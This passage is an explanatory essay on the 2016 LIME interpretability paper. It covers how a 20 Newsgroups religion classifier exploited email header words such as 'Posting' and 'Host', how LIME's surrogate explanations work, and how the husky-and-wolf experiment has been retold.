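# The LIME finding that a 20 Newsgroups classifier relied on email headers

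## The classifier and the header words it learned

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method for explaining a single prediction of any machine-learning classifier. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the input. The paper's main example was a classifier that distinguished atheist from Christian newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the header lines above each message and have no connection to either belief. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

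### Sorting posts by their words

A text classifier is a program that assigns labels to text, such as "spam" or "not spam", or "atheist" or "Christian". A developer gives a learning algorithm hundreds or thousands of texts with their correct labels (the training data), and the algorithm adjusts the program until its labels mostly match the correct ones. The developer keeps some texts from the same collection out of training to test the classifier. The share of these that it labels correctly is its held-out accuracy.

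The algorithm works on numbers, so the developer first turns each text into a bag of words, which is a list of the words it contains, usually with a count for each. This discards the order and position of the words, so "Host" counts the same whether it appeared in an email header or in a sentence about the Eucharist.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine on such lists. This algorithm separates two classes with the boundary that has the widest margin, and the version they chose allows the boundary to curve. With a curved boundary, words have no fixed weights that a person could read off. In the tutorial for their software and in *LIME*, a blog post of April 2016, they also used a random forest, in which 500 decision trees vote on the label. It reached 92.4% accuracy on the test posts and an F-score of 0.92, a measure that combines the share of a class's posts that a classifier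 finds with how often it is right when it assigns that class. The random forest learned the same header words, but the 94% figure is for the support vector machine.

Both classifiers learned from 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection for testing text classifiers. Newsgroups were the discussion boards of Usenet, a network older than the web. The original collection holds about a thousand articles from each of twenty groups, on subjects from hockey to cryptography. According to the UCI KDD Archive's *20 Newsgroups* (1999), the articles include their headers, signature files and quotations from other articles. Ken Lang probably assembled the collection for a 1995 paper on filtering netnews. The two groups relevant here are alt.atheism and soc.religion.christian.

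A header is the block of technical lines above a post. One post to comp.graphics, which appears in scikit-learn's *Working With Text Data*, a tutorial for a free Python library of machine-learning tools, begins like this:

- `From: sd345@city.ac.uk (Michael Collier)`, the sender's address and name
- `Subject: Converting images to HP LaserJet III?`
- `Nntp-Posting-Host: hampton`, the computer from which the post entered the network

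Splitting the "Nntp-Posting-Host" header at its hyphens produces three words, "Nntp", "Posting" and "Host", which the learning algorithm treats like any other words. "Nntp", written "NNTP" in many posts, refers to the protocol that carried Usenet traffic.

### How "Posting" came to mean atheist

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but not in the situations where the model is meant to work. The word "Posting" is a very clear example. Ribeiro and colleagues found it in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts were labeled atheist.

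The scikit-learn version of the collection, which splits the posts by date, has 480 training posts from alt.atheism and 599 from soc.religion.christian, according to the listing in Hugging Face's *20 Newsgroups*. That makes 1,079 posts, so 22% is about 237, of which roughly 235 were atheist. The blog post *LIME* gives slightly more precise figures of 21.6% and only two Christian posts, which works out at 233 posts, 231 of them atheist. The word therefore appeared in nearly half of the atheist posts and about one in three hundred of the Christian ones.

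On the counts above, a rule that labels a post atheist if it contains "Posting" and Christian otherwise would be right for 828 of the 1,079 training posts, or 77%. Answering "Christian" every time would get 56%. A real classifier can use thousands of words, some of them to do with religion, so it can do much better than 77%. But a learning algorithm that rewards correct labels is likely to give "Posting" a large role, and nothing in the training data counts against it.

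The test data doesn't expose the shortcut either. The held-out posts came from the same two groups, and according to the blog post, "Posting" also appears in almost 20% of them, with again only two from the Christian group. That is around 140 of the 717 test posts, and the one-word rule would score about 75%. Accuracy measures how many answers are correct, not how the classifier reached them, so a shortcut that works in both the training and test data raises accuracy on both.

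Splitting the posts by date does not help much either. It is a stricter test than splitting them at random, because the classifier has to label posts written after those it learned from. This might expose reliance on a word tied to a short-lived argument, but not on a header line that kept appearing in the same groups after the cut-off.

The people who prepared this version removed the headers that openly identify the group, including "Newsgroups", "Path" and "Followup-To", according to the dataset's loading code at Hugging Face. They left in a line that only correlates with the group, and a person reading the posts is much less likely to notice that correlation.

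The sources differ in which words they list besides "Posting". Ribeiro and colleagues name "Posting", "Host" and "Re" (the mark of a reply in a subject line), and add that even without the headers the classifier picks out the names of prolific posters, such as "Keith". Email addresses are not in that list but appear in the tutorial for their software, which also mentions institution names, and in the scikit-learn documentation.

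The names can remain after headers are deleted because people quote one another. In scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, an example that uses four of the groups, "keith" and "caltech" are among the five most influential words for atheism. The developers trace "caltech" to sender addresses in quoted messages, and the example post they print quotes a Keith who wrote from a Caltech address. Deleting the reply's header would leave his name in the body.

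*Interpretability*, a set of lecture slides by Boyd-Graber adapted from Ribeiro's, includes an invented post that declares Christianity the one true religion. The sender's first name is Keith, and the header has a posting-host line. According to notes on the slide, one of these two features occurs in 21% of the training posts, almost all of them atheist, and the other occurs in 11%, all of them atheist. A reader would immediately label the post Christian, but a classifier trained on these newsgroups has strong evidence that it is atheist.

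### Four accuracies

Ribeiro and colleagues built the "religion dataset" to test the support vector machine outside the newsgroups. It contained 819 pages from atheist websites and 819 from Christian ones, which they found through the DMOZ web directory and human-curated lists. They also trained a cleaned version of the classifier after removing by hand many of the features that do not generalise.

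| Support vector machine | Held-out newsgroup posts | Religion dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The religion dataset has equal numbers of pages in each class, so random guessing would label 50% correctly on average, or 819 of the 1,638 pages. The original classifier labelled about 939 correctly. That margin is too large to be luck, so the classifier had learned something about religion, though not much.

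Cleaning costs 5.4 points on the newsgroup posts and gains 11.7 on the web pages, which is some 190 more pages right. Anyone who chose between the two classifiers by held-out accuracy would choose the worse one. (Ribeiro and colleagues later asked crowd workers to make the same choice from explanations.)

The fall from 94.0% to 57.3% should not be attributed entirely to headers, because the cleaned classifier's accuracy also falls, from 88.6% to 69.0%. This 19.6-point drop is more than half the original classifier's 36.7-point drop. Some artefacts may have survived the cleaning, which removed "many" features but not all. Web pages also differ from 1993 Usenet posts in length, style and what the author assumes the reader knows, so even a classifier that had learned only genuine religious vocabulary would probably lose accuracy on them. The four accuracy figures cannot separate these causes.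 They also cannot isolate the headers' share of the 11.7-point gain from cleaning, because the cleaning presumably removed posters' names as well as header words.

The headers could also hurt the classifier's accuracy on web pages, which have no posting-host line. In the training data, 846 posts lacked the word "Posting", and 597 of those, or 71%, were Christian. The word's absence was therefore mild evidence that a post was Christian, and the word would be absent from nearly every page in the religion dataset. The original classifier probably labeled too many atheist pages Christian for this reason, but this is a guess because Ribeiro and colleagues give only the overall accuracy.

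### The warning that already existed

The developers of scikit-learn had described the artefact by 2014, before LIME, in *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, the guide to their copy of the collection. They trained a multinomial Naive Bayes classifier on four groups: atheism, miscellaneous religion, computer graphics and space. Naive Bayes learns one weight per word for each class, so one can see what it relies on by printing the words with the largest weights. For atheism, the top ten included "keith", "caltech", "livesey" and "edu", along with "atheists" and "god".

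From such lists the developers drew up a catalogue of what the classifier had overfitted to:

- headers such as NNTP-Posting-Host and Distribution, which occur more often in some groups than in others
- signs that the sender belonged to a university, in the header or the signature
- the word "article", which reflects how often people in a group quote earlier posts
- the names and email addresses of people who were posting at the time

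The note on the code change that introduced the remedy, *ENH Add filters on newsgroup text*, lists "nntp", "posting" and "host" as three of the most informative features for many classifiers. LIME later highlighted the same words.

The remedy was an option to strip headers, signature blocks and quoted passages from the posts, and the developers advised everyone who evaluates text classifiers on this collection to use it. Their Naive Bayes classifier had an F-score of 0.88 on the original test posts. When they stripped the test posts without retraining the classifier, the score fell to 0.78.

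They then stripped the training posts too and reported 0.73, saying that the classifier "loses even more" that way. But the code for the 0.73 trains a different variant of Naive Bayes (Bernoulli, which records only whether a word is present), so the further drop combines the effects of changing the data and changing the algorithm. The fall from 0.88 to 0.78 is more reliable, but it comes from a task with four groups, two of which have nothing to do with religion, so it isn't comparable with the support vector machine's accuracies.

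Stripping the metadata does not completely solve the problem. In the later worked example, scikit-learn's developers still call the scores with metadata over-optimistic, but they describe their filters as simple heuristics that are far from perfect. They also leave the filters off by default, so someone who loads the collection without changing the default settings gets the headers.

Ribeiro and colleagues knew of the warning. The tutorial for their software refers to the scikit-learn guide's finding about Naive Bayes, then tests whether a random forest has the same problem. The artefact had already been documented in a model with readable weights, so the new problem in 2016 was how to find it in a model without them.

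People missed the problem even though it was on record. Ribeiro and colleagues remark that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for this task that would not generalise. They also cite a 2014 study by Groce and colleagues, in which participants went through many classifier mistakes of different kinds and still failed to see what was wrong with the newsgroup data. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that examining raw data is not enough.

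Examining the classifier's mistakes may also fail to reveal a shortcut. A shortcut that works on the test data mostly produces correct answers, so the posts that would reveal it are largely ones the classifier got right, which nobody has an obvious reason to open. The blog post *LIME* gives the example of an atheist post that the random forest correctly labelled atheist, with "Host" and "NNTP" among the words that most influenced the prediction.

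## How LIME explains a prediction

LIME can explain any single prediction a classifier makes, including a correct one. It only needs to submit texts to the classifier and read the probabilities returned, without access to the classifier's internals, so it works on the support vector machine and the random forest as well as on Naive Bayes.

A complicated classifier's behaviour near one particular post is often simple enough to approximate with a weighted sum of a few words, even though a short list of words cannot describe its behaviour on every possible post. This weighted sum is the surrogate model, and its weights are the explanation.

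### From one post to a list of weights

For text, the procedure has six steps:

1. LIME lists the distinct words of the post.
2. It makes thousands of copies of the post with random words deleted.
3. It sends each copy to the classifier and records the probability of one class, say "Christian".
4. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original post.
5. It selects K words, where K is a number that the user chooses.
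6. It fits a weight to each of these words, so that their sum comes as close as possible to the recorded probabilities.

The correct label of the post plays no part in this, because the surrogate imitates the classifier, mistakes included.

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the software makes the copies. For each copy, it randomly chooses how many words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then randomly chooses which ones. It deletes every occurrence of a chosen word. The resulting text is barely English. For example, eli5's *TextExplainer*, a tutorial for another implementation of LIME, shows a copy in which a sentence of more than twenty words about kidney stones is reduced to "As my kidney, isn' any can".

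Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

`ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]`

Here x is the post and f is the classifier, so f(x) is the probability it gives the chosen class. G is a family of simple models, here weighted sums of words, and g is one member of it. L measures how poorly g approximates f near x, and πₓ defines what counts as near. Ω(g) is a complexity penalty, which is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite if it uses more. The explanation, ξ(x), is the g with the smallest sum of L and Ω(g).

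The measure of bad imitation is a weighted squared loss:

`L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²`

The sum runs over all the altered copies. Each copy appears in two forms: z is the text that the classifier receives, and z′ is a row of ones and zeros that marks which words of the original are still present. The surrogate's output g(z′) is the sum of the weights of the words still present. The bracket is therefore the surrogate's error on one copy, and πₓ(z) sets how much that error counts. It comes from an exponential kernel:

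`πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)`

D is the distance between the copy and the original, measured for text as cosine distance. It is 0 for an identical copy and approaches 1 when almost all the words have been removed. The kernel width σ controls how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. With a small σ, only copies missing only a few words have much influence, while with a very large σ, all copies count almost equally.

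Mardaoui and Garreau show that the distance depends only on the share of distinct words that LIME has deleted. If that share is t, the distance is 1 − √(1 − t). They also give the software's version of the kernel, which has 2σ² where the paper has σ², and its default width of 0.25. (The reference for the LIME package lists the width as 25 because the code multiplies distances by 100.) At these settings, a copy has a weight of 0.98 if it has lost a tenth of its distinct words, 0.50 if it has lost half, and 0.02 if it has lost nine tenths.

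Finding the best K words exactly would be too slow, so Ribeiro and colleagues approximate the choice with Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the total size of the weights. LIME starts with a penalty heavy enough to make every weight zero, then relaxes it until K words have nonzero weights. Because the penalty also shrinks these weights, LIME discards them and fits new ones for the same words by least squares.

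The package's defaults differ a little from this. For explanations of up to six words, the package uses forward selection, which adds words one at a time. The final fit is a ridge regression, which mildly penalizes large weights. It includes an intercept, a constant added to the sum of the weights.

Running the classifier on the altered copies of the input takes most of the computing time. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 copies.

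### Document 83

The tutorial for the LIME software applies LIME to the random forest and an atheist post, number 83 in the test set. The forest gave this post a 0.414 probability of being Christian and so correctly labelled it atheist. With K set to 6, LIME returned "Posting" (−0.157), "Host" (−0.132), "NNTP" (−0.097), "edu" (−0.051), "have" (−0.011) and "There" (−0.010).

The weights are in units of the probability of "Christian", so a word with a negative weight pushes the prediction towards atheism. The words with the largest weights all come from the email header. The other two, "have" and "There", hardly affect the prediction.

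These numbers describe the surrogate, which could be a poor imitation of the forest. The developers of eli5 ask of their own example how one can be sure that an explanation is not "just a nice-looking lie". The way to find out is to go back to the classifier. If "Posting" and "Host" matter as much as their weights imply, then removing both should raise the probability of "Christian" by 0.157 + 0.132, or 0.29. In the tutorial it rose from 0.414 to 0.684, which is 0.27. (The tutorial also gives 0.27 as the predicted change, but the weights printed there add up to 0.29.)

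The surrogate's estimate of the effect's size was therefore nearly correct. The new probability is also above one half, so without these two header words the forest would have misclassified the atheist's post as Christian. Removing them switched a net total of about 135 of the 500 trees' votes to Christian.

The check is fairly loose because it tests only the sum of two weights, so weights of −0.25 and −0.04 would also have passed. It also does not exactly repeat what LIME does. The tutorial's code sets the two words to zero in the list of numbers that represents the post. LIME deletes words from the text, which would also have increased the numbers for the remaining words, because the software rescales each list to a fixed vector length.

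The result also holds for a different random forest. Salesforce's *LIME for text classification* explains the same post with a newly trained forest, and the first four words in its explanation are "Host", "NNTP", "Posting" and "edu". "Organization", "Lines" and "Subject", which are also names of header lines, appear further down.

### Why LIME deletes several words at once

Deleting one word at a time and recording the change would be simpler, but it can miss words that affect the output. Suppose that a model outputs 1 if a post contains "Posting" or "Host" and 0 otherwise, and that a given post contains both. Deleting either word changes nothing because the other is still there, so neither appears to matter, although the output depends only on these two words. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) made this objection to earlier explanation methods in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications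 using Game Theory*, using the expression "1 OR 1". It applies to the newsgroups because a single header line supplies "Nntp", "Posting" and "Host" together.

Some of LIME's copies lack both words, and these reveal the dependence. An unweighted linear fit to the four possible combinations, with an intercept, gives each word a weight of 0.5 and sets the intercept at 0.25:

| "Posting" | "Host" | Model | Surrogate |
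|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 1 | 1.25 |
| present | deleted | 1 | 0.75 |
| deleted | present | 1 | 0.75 |
| deleted | deleted | 0 | 0.25 |

The surrogate gives the right words equal weight, but it is off by 0.25 in every row because no weighted sum can reproduce an "or". Its weights imply that deleting one word would lower the output by 0.5, when the output would stay the same. They correctly imply that deleting both would lower it by 1. A LIME weight is therefore a kind of average effect over many combinations of deletions, and it can be wrong for any single combination.

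The result also depends on how the copies are weighted. The less the copies missing both words count, the closer both words' weights come to zero, which is the same misleading result as deleting one word at a time.

LIME can also distinguish between words that play different roles in a rule. Lopardo and Garreau (2022) report in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* that, for a rule of the form "(A and B) or C", LIME gives equal weights to A and B and a larger weight to C, which is sufficient by itself.

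### Tests with known answers and simulated users

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the classifier actually uses. It is hard to measure on a classifier that nobody can interpret, so Ribeiro and colleagues used two interpretable kinds. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to sort book and DVD reviews into positive and negative, and limited each classifier to at most 10 words per review. They then used LIME to pick 10 words for each prediction and measured what share of the words the classifier had used were among them. On average, LIME found more than 90% of those words for both kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews.

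One method compared with LIME was a greedy procedure that removes the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changes. It did much worse on the decision trees than on logistic regression because, as in the toy case, removing a single word from a review often doesn't change a tree's output.

The 90% figure is good evidence that LIME finds the right words in simple models. It does not measure whether the weights are the right size, and both kinds of classifier tested were far simpler than the support vector machine trained on the newsgroups.

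The next test was about trust in single predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues labeled a random quarter of the words untrustworthy, as a stand-in for features like newsgroup headers. They counted a prediction as untrustworthy if it changed when they removed all those words from the review. A simulated user, who saw only the explanation, removed the untrustworthy words listed there and distrusted the prediction if the surrogate's prediction changed.

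LIME's F1 score (out of 100) was between 91.8 and 96.7 across four kinds of classifier and the two sets of reviews. The Parzen baseline, which approximates the whole classifier with a smooth function and picks the words with the steepest gradients, scored between 81.7 and 94.3. LIME led by as much as 12.6 points, for logistic regression on the book reviews, but by less than 2 points for the random forests.

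The greedy procedure scored only 45.0 to 58.1, partly because it produces no weights, so its simulated users had to distrust every prediction with an untrustworthy word in the explanation, however little the word mattered. The test also suits LIME because it defines trustworthiness by the effect of removing words, and LIME fits its surrogate to that same effect.

### Choosing which posts to explain

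Each explanation covers only one post, and reading one for every post is impractical. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use a procedure called submodular pick to choose a few predictions whose explanations together cover the most important features. The user sets a budget B, the number of explanations they are willing to read.

LIME explains every post in a collection and puts the absolute values of the weights in a table W, with a row for each post and a column for each word. The importance of word j is the square root of its column total, `Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)`, so words that explain many posts score highly. The coverage of a set of posts is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations.

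In this invented example, 1 means that the word appears in the explanation of the post:

| | Posting | Host | Keith | church | faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Post 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Post 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Post 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Importance | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Post 2 has the highest coverage, 4.56, so the procedure picks it first. Posts 1 and 3 would add nothing, because the reader has already seen all their words. Post 4 adds 2.00, so it comes second even though its coverage is the lowest of the four. With a budget of two, the reader sees both the header words and the religious ones.

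Finding the best set of posts is computationally intractable for large collections, but picking the post that adds the most coverage at each step guarantees at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best possible coverage. This holds because coverage is submodular, meaning that a post never adds more coverage after other posts have joined the selection than it would have added before.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the procedure on an artificial version of the newsgroup problem. They added 10 meaningless features to the reviews. Each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other in the training and validation data, but in 10% of both classes in the test data. They trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1% but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%.

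A simulated user marked the meaningless features that appeared in a given number of explanations, then chose whichever of two random forests made fewer predictions that depended on them. Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick found the better forest more often than any other combination of explanation method and way of choosing reviews. Its advantage over LIME with randomly chosen reviews was greatest when the user saw only a few explanations. However, the simulated user recognised every meaningless feature it saw, which a real user may not.

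### What deletion cannot express

For images, LIME divides the picture into super-pixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) and greys out random patches instead of deleting words. The rest of the procedure is the same, and the explanation consists of the patches with the largest weights.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out that some properties do not belong to any part of the input that LIME can remove. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, no set of patches can explain the label, since the tone is in all of them. The developers of eli5 showed a similar problem with text. They wrote a model that assigned a post to the medical group if it contained the word "medication" or had an odd number of characters. Their version of LIME highlighted "medication" but missed the rule about length. The surrogate agreed with the model on about 79% of altered copies,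 weighted by closeness to the original post, compared with 99% when the model was a real classifier, so in this case a user could have noticed that the explanation was incomplete.

Ribeiro and colleagues also note that a prediction may have no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the post. The surrogate is a weighted sum, so it can follow a curved boundary only where a short stretch of the boundary is nearly straight.

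## What people did with the explanations, including the husky and wolf study

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME's explanations on people in three experiments. Two used the newsgroup classifiers, and their subjects were workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The third used photographs of huskies and wolves, and its subjects had training in machine learning.

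### Choosing between two classifiers

In the first experiment, each worker compared the original support vector machine with the cleaned one. The workers knew something about religion but were not machine-learning experts. They saw six posts, each with the six words that an explanation method had picked out for each classifier. They then chose the classifier they thought would work better in the real world and gave a reason.

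Ribeiro described the set-up in a 2016 interview on the Data Skeptic podcast, *Trusting Machine Learning Models with LIME*. He said the researchers told workers that the classifiers were meant for web pages, and that the two mostly gave the same label for different reasons.

The explanations came either from LIME or from the greedy word-removal procedure. The researchers chose the posts either at random or by submodular pick. This makes four conditions, with 100 people in each. The table gives the share who chose the cleaned classifier, which was the right answer:

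| Explanations | Random posts | Submodular pick |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 68% | 75% |
| LIME | 80% | 89% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Most workers said they chose the classifier whose words had more to do with the subject, though a few got confused and chose for arbitrary reasons.

Ribeiro quoted the 89% figure in the interview, and Singh quoted it in the slides for a talk, *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*. Singh's chart compares LIME with guessing and leaves out the greedy procedure. When submodular pick chose the posts, the greedy procedure led 75% of people to the right answer, so LIME itself accounts for 14 of the 39 points gained over guessing.

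The greedy procedure did this well even though it had failed badly with simulated users, who needed to know how much each word mattered. The workers didn't need accurate weights, or any weights, because the choice is easy when one list includes "Posting" and "Host" and the other has words about religion.

With 100 people per condition, some of these differences could be due to chance. Averaged over the two ways of choosing posts, LIME beat the greedy procedure by 13 points, about three times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). Submodular pick beat random choice by 8 points, about twice the standard error. Ribeiro and colleagues write that submodular pick "greatly improves" people's choices, which is a bit strong for that result.

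No group saw the posts and labels without explanations, so the 50% baseline is an assumption. It is a reasonable one if the two classifiers mostly gave the same labels.

The larger problem is that the workers' task was easier than the one a developer usually faces. They only had to choose the better of two existing classifiers. A developer with a single classifier has to decide whether a few odd words in its explanations are bad enough to matter, with nothing to compare them to.

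### Deleting words

In the second experiment, which is closer to that situation, workers saw explanations from only the original classifier and marked the words it should not use. Each worker saw explanations for ten posts, with ten words in each explanation. The researchers then removed the marked words from the training data and retrained the classifier.

The workers did this in three rounds. In the first, ten workers each produced one classifier. Five new workers then examined each of these, which gave 50 classifiers, and five more examined each of the 50, which gave 250. None of the workers knew that the religion dataset existed, so they could only judge the words by their meaning.

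After three rounds with submodular pick, average accuracy on the religion dataset rose from 57.3% to "72% or something", Ribeiro told Data Skeptic. He later put it at 74%. That gain means roughly 240 to 270 more of the 1,638 pages were classified correctly. Both figures are higher than the 69.0% accuracy of a classifier that Ribeiro cleaned without LIME, by writing search patterns for headers and names.

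Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so a chain of three took just under 11 minutes. Chains removed an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with randomly chosen posts, and the chains with random posts also ended with lower accuracy. The workers largely agreed on which words to remove. Of the 200 words, at least half of the workers selected 174, and all of them selected 68. When the first worker in a chain did a poor job, later workers tended to correct it.

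Three rounds of ten posts with ten words each come to at most 300 different words, so workers in a chain that removed 200 threw out at least two thirds of the words they were shown. This suggests the classifier was bad, since ordinary readers found most of the words it relied on irrelevant, not just a few from the headers.

This is the most impressive of the three experiments, because it showed a measured improvement on data the workers had never seen. It is less clear how much of the improvement is due to LIME. The researchers compared two ways of choosing posts, but they didn't have a group choose words to delete from a simpler list, such as the words most strongly associated with each newsgroup. That list would also have contained "Posting" and "Keith". The comparison with Ribeiro's own cleaning doesn't settle this, because he used a different tool and was only one person.

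Both experiments also depended on people already knowing which words should matter. Almost anyone can see that "Host" has nothing to do with God. Ribeiro told Data Skeptic that he didn't know how useful LIME would be for something like genome data, where people may have no such intuitions.

### Huskies and wolves

Workers chose a classifier in one newsgroup experiment and deleted words in the other. The third experiment tested whether people could work out for themselves what a classifier had learned, and whether they would stop trusting it.

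Ribeiro told Data Skeptic that the researchers were trying to recreate an old story that machine-learning professors tell in lectures. In the story, a program learns to find camouflaged tanks in photographs and gets a perfect score, then fails completely in the field. It had learned to recognise the time of day, because all the photographs with tanks were taken in one part of the day and all those without in another. Ribeiro said he didn't know how true the story was.

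Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They ran the photographs through Inception, an image-recognition network that Google had already trained, and took the output of its first max-pooling layer, an early stage that responds to simple patterns like edges and patches of colour. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per feature, on that output.

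As the researchers had planned, the classifier labeled each of 60 other photographs "wolf" if it had snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" if it didn't, whatever the animal looked like.

The researchers showed 27 people ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight of which were correct. The classifier mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The researchers asked the subjects whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The subjects then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the patches of each image that most influenced the prediction, and answered the same questions again.

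Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each person had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The February 2016 preprint describes the subjects as graduate students and professors in machine learning and its applications. The version published at the KDD conference that August describes them as graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. The results are the same in both, so only the description of the subjects changed. Under either description, the subjects had probably heard of spurious correlations, which is why the researchers chose them.

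The change in the second row is too big to be a fluke, even with only 27 people. At least 13 people who had not named snow before did so afterwards. If people were as likely to drop the idea as to pick it up, 13 changes in the same direction would happen about once in 4,000 tries. The evidence for the fall in trust is weaker. Seven changes in the same direction would happen by chance about once in 64 tries, and the evidence is weaker still if anyone moved the other way.

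The lack of a control group is a more serious weakness. Everyone answered the questions twice about the same ten photographs, so they had more time to think before their second answers. Being asked again right after seeing new material is also a strong hint that the first answer needs changing. A second group that saw the photographs twice without explanations would have shown how much these effects mattered. I would be surprised if they accounted for all 13 people, but there is no way to tell from the data.

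The ten photographs also made the snow rule easier to find. Both mistakes were exceptions to it, so a careful person could work out the rule by comparing them with the other eight, and 12 people named snow or the background without any help. Real test data seldom includes such helpful examples, and the held-out newsgroup posts contained hardly any exceptions to the "Posting" rule.

The subjects saw only a bad classifier. If explanations simply make people more suspicious of any classifier, trust would have fallen here too, and the drop would have looked like good judgement. Testing this would require also showing people a sound classifier to see whether they kept trusting it. Ribeiro told Data Skeptic that the researchers had set up models they knew to be untrustworthy to see if people could figure it out, and that he didn't know how he would measure justified trust in a good one.

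### A rebuild in Utrecht

J.E. van Busschbach rebuilt the husky and wolf classifier for a 2023 bachelor's thesis at Utrecht University, *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*. The thesis had no human subjects, so it tests whether LIME marks the snow, but not whether people learn anything from seeing it marked.

The original photographs were not available, so van Busschbach collected new ones from Google Images, 20 for training and 10 for testing. Again, every wolf had snow under it and no husky did. The logistic regression used pixel colours directly instead of Inception's output, and it got 7 of the 10 test photographs right.

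For a wolf on snow, LIME highlighted mostly snow in the lower half of the picture, plus one of the wolf's legs. Most of the training wolves had a brown patch in about the same place. For a husky on snow, which the classifier called a wolf, LIME again highlighted snow at the bottom, along with a white patch at the upper left. The highlighted patches shifted somewhat when van Busschbach changed the random seed or filled the hidden patches with black instead of grey, but the bias towards snow was still visible.

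The third picture was an ordinary husky without snow. The classifier labelled it correctly, but LIME's explanation was blank. LIME hides parts of a picture but never adds anything, so none of the altered copies had snow in them and the classifier called every one a husky. Because the label never changed, all the weights were zero. This was partly because van Busschbach's rebuild recorded only the label for each copy. LIME normally records probabilities, which would have varied a little, but even then it could not have highlighted snow that wasn't in the picture.

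LIME also can't show when the newsgroup classifier relies on the absence of a word. If the classifier labels a web page Christian partly because the page lacks the word "Posting", LIME has no "Posting" to delete, so its explanation will list only words that are on the page. The classifier's reliance on headers shows up in explanations of posts that have headers.

### How the story changed

The husky and wolf study, which was modelled on the neural net tank story, has become a popular cautionary tale, and people often leave out that the researchers planted the flaw. About a year after the study, in a 2017 article on data science, Evgeniy Nikolaychuk wrote that a neural network had learned to tell dogs from wolves from the grass and snow in the pictures, as if this were an accident. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that traces the tank story through decades of retellings and concludes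 that it probably never happened, corrects him by quoting the LIME paper, which states that the researchers trained the bad classifier intentionally.

Some of the confusion came from Singh's own university and slides. A report by the University of California, Irvine (UCI), where Singh teaches, on one of his talks says that one of his students made the classifier in a few hours and that it "seemed to work—at first." A reader would naturally conclude that the student had made an honest mistake. Singh's slides include the line "Only 1 mistake!", although the study's subjects saw two, and then call the classifier a "great snow detector". The slides don't mention that the researchers chose the training photographs to produce a snow detector, though Singh may have said so aloud.

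Other retellings attribute the mistake to the wrong model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) write in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that LIME showed an Inception-V3 model relied on snow to identify wolves. Inception only supplied the features, and the logistic regression on top of it learned the link between snow and wolves from 20 photographs. Ribeiro and colleagues encouraged this reading by referring in their paper to what "the neural network" was picking up on, and Ribeiro used the same words in the interview.

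The husky and wolf study used a small classifier, which learned the one pattern its makers had deliberately put in the training data: wolves appeared with snow. It therefore gives little reason to worry about large networks trained in the ordinary way. The newsgroup classifier is much better evidence for concern because nobody planted the headers in its data.

People use the two examples to support two claims, one of which is that high held-out accuracy can hide a shortcut. The newsgroup classifier's poor accuracy on web pages proves this without LIME. The husky study adds almost no support, because its subjects saw a classifier that got two of its ten predictions wrong.

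The other claim is that explanations will reveal the shortcut. The three human experiments addressed this claim in favourable cases. The researchers already knew about the flaw, it consisted of words or image patches that LIME could remove, and it looked unreasonable to anyone who saw it.

Adebayo and colleagues accept that neural networks tend to rely on shortcuts, citing a 2020 article on shortcut learning by Geirhos and colleagues. They cite the husky study for the separate claim that explanations can expose these shortcuts. They then cite five studies against that claim, in which practitioners and researchers struggled to find such flaws with explanations. Their own experiments tested what happens when people don't know what to look for.

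## How far LIME's explanations can be trusted

To expose a shortcut, a LIME explanation has to list words the classifier relies on, and roughly the same words on each run. The reader also has to notice that something is wrong. Later research supports LIME's ability to identify single words like "Posting" more than its ability to capture combinations of words or produce stable results. There is little evidence that explanations help people find a flaw they don't already suspect.

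### Single words and combinations

The 2016 paper tested whether LIME found the words that simple classifiers used. Mardaoui and Garreau calculated the weights LIME gives those words as the number of altered copies grows. They left out the step that selects K words, so in their analysis every word in the text gets a weight.

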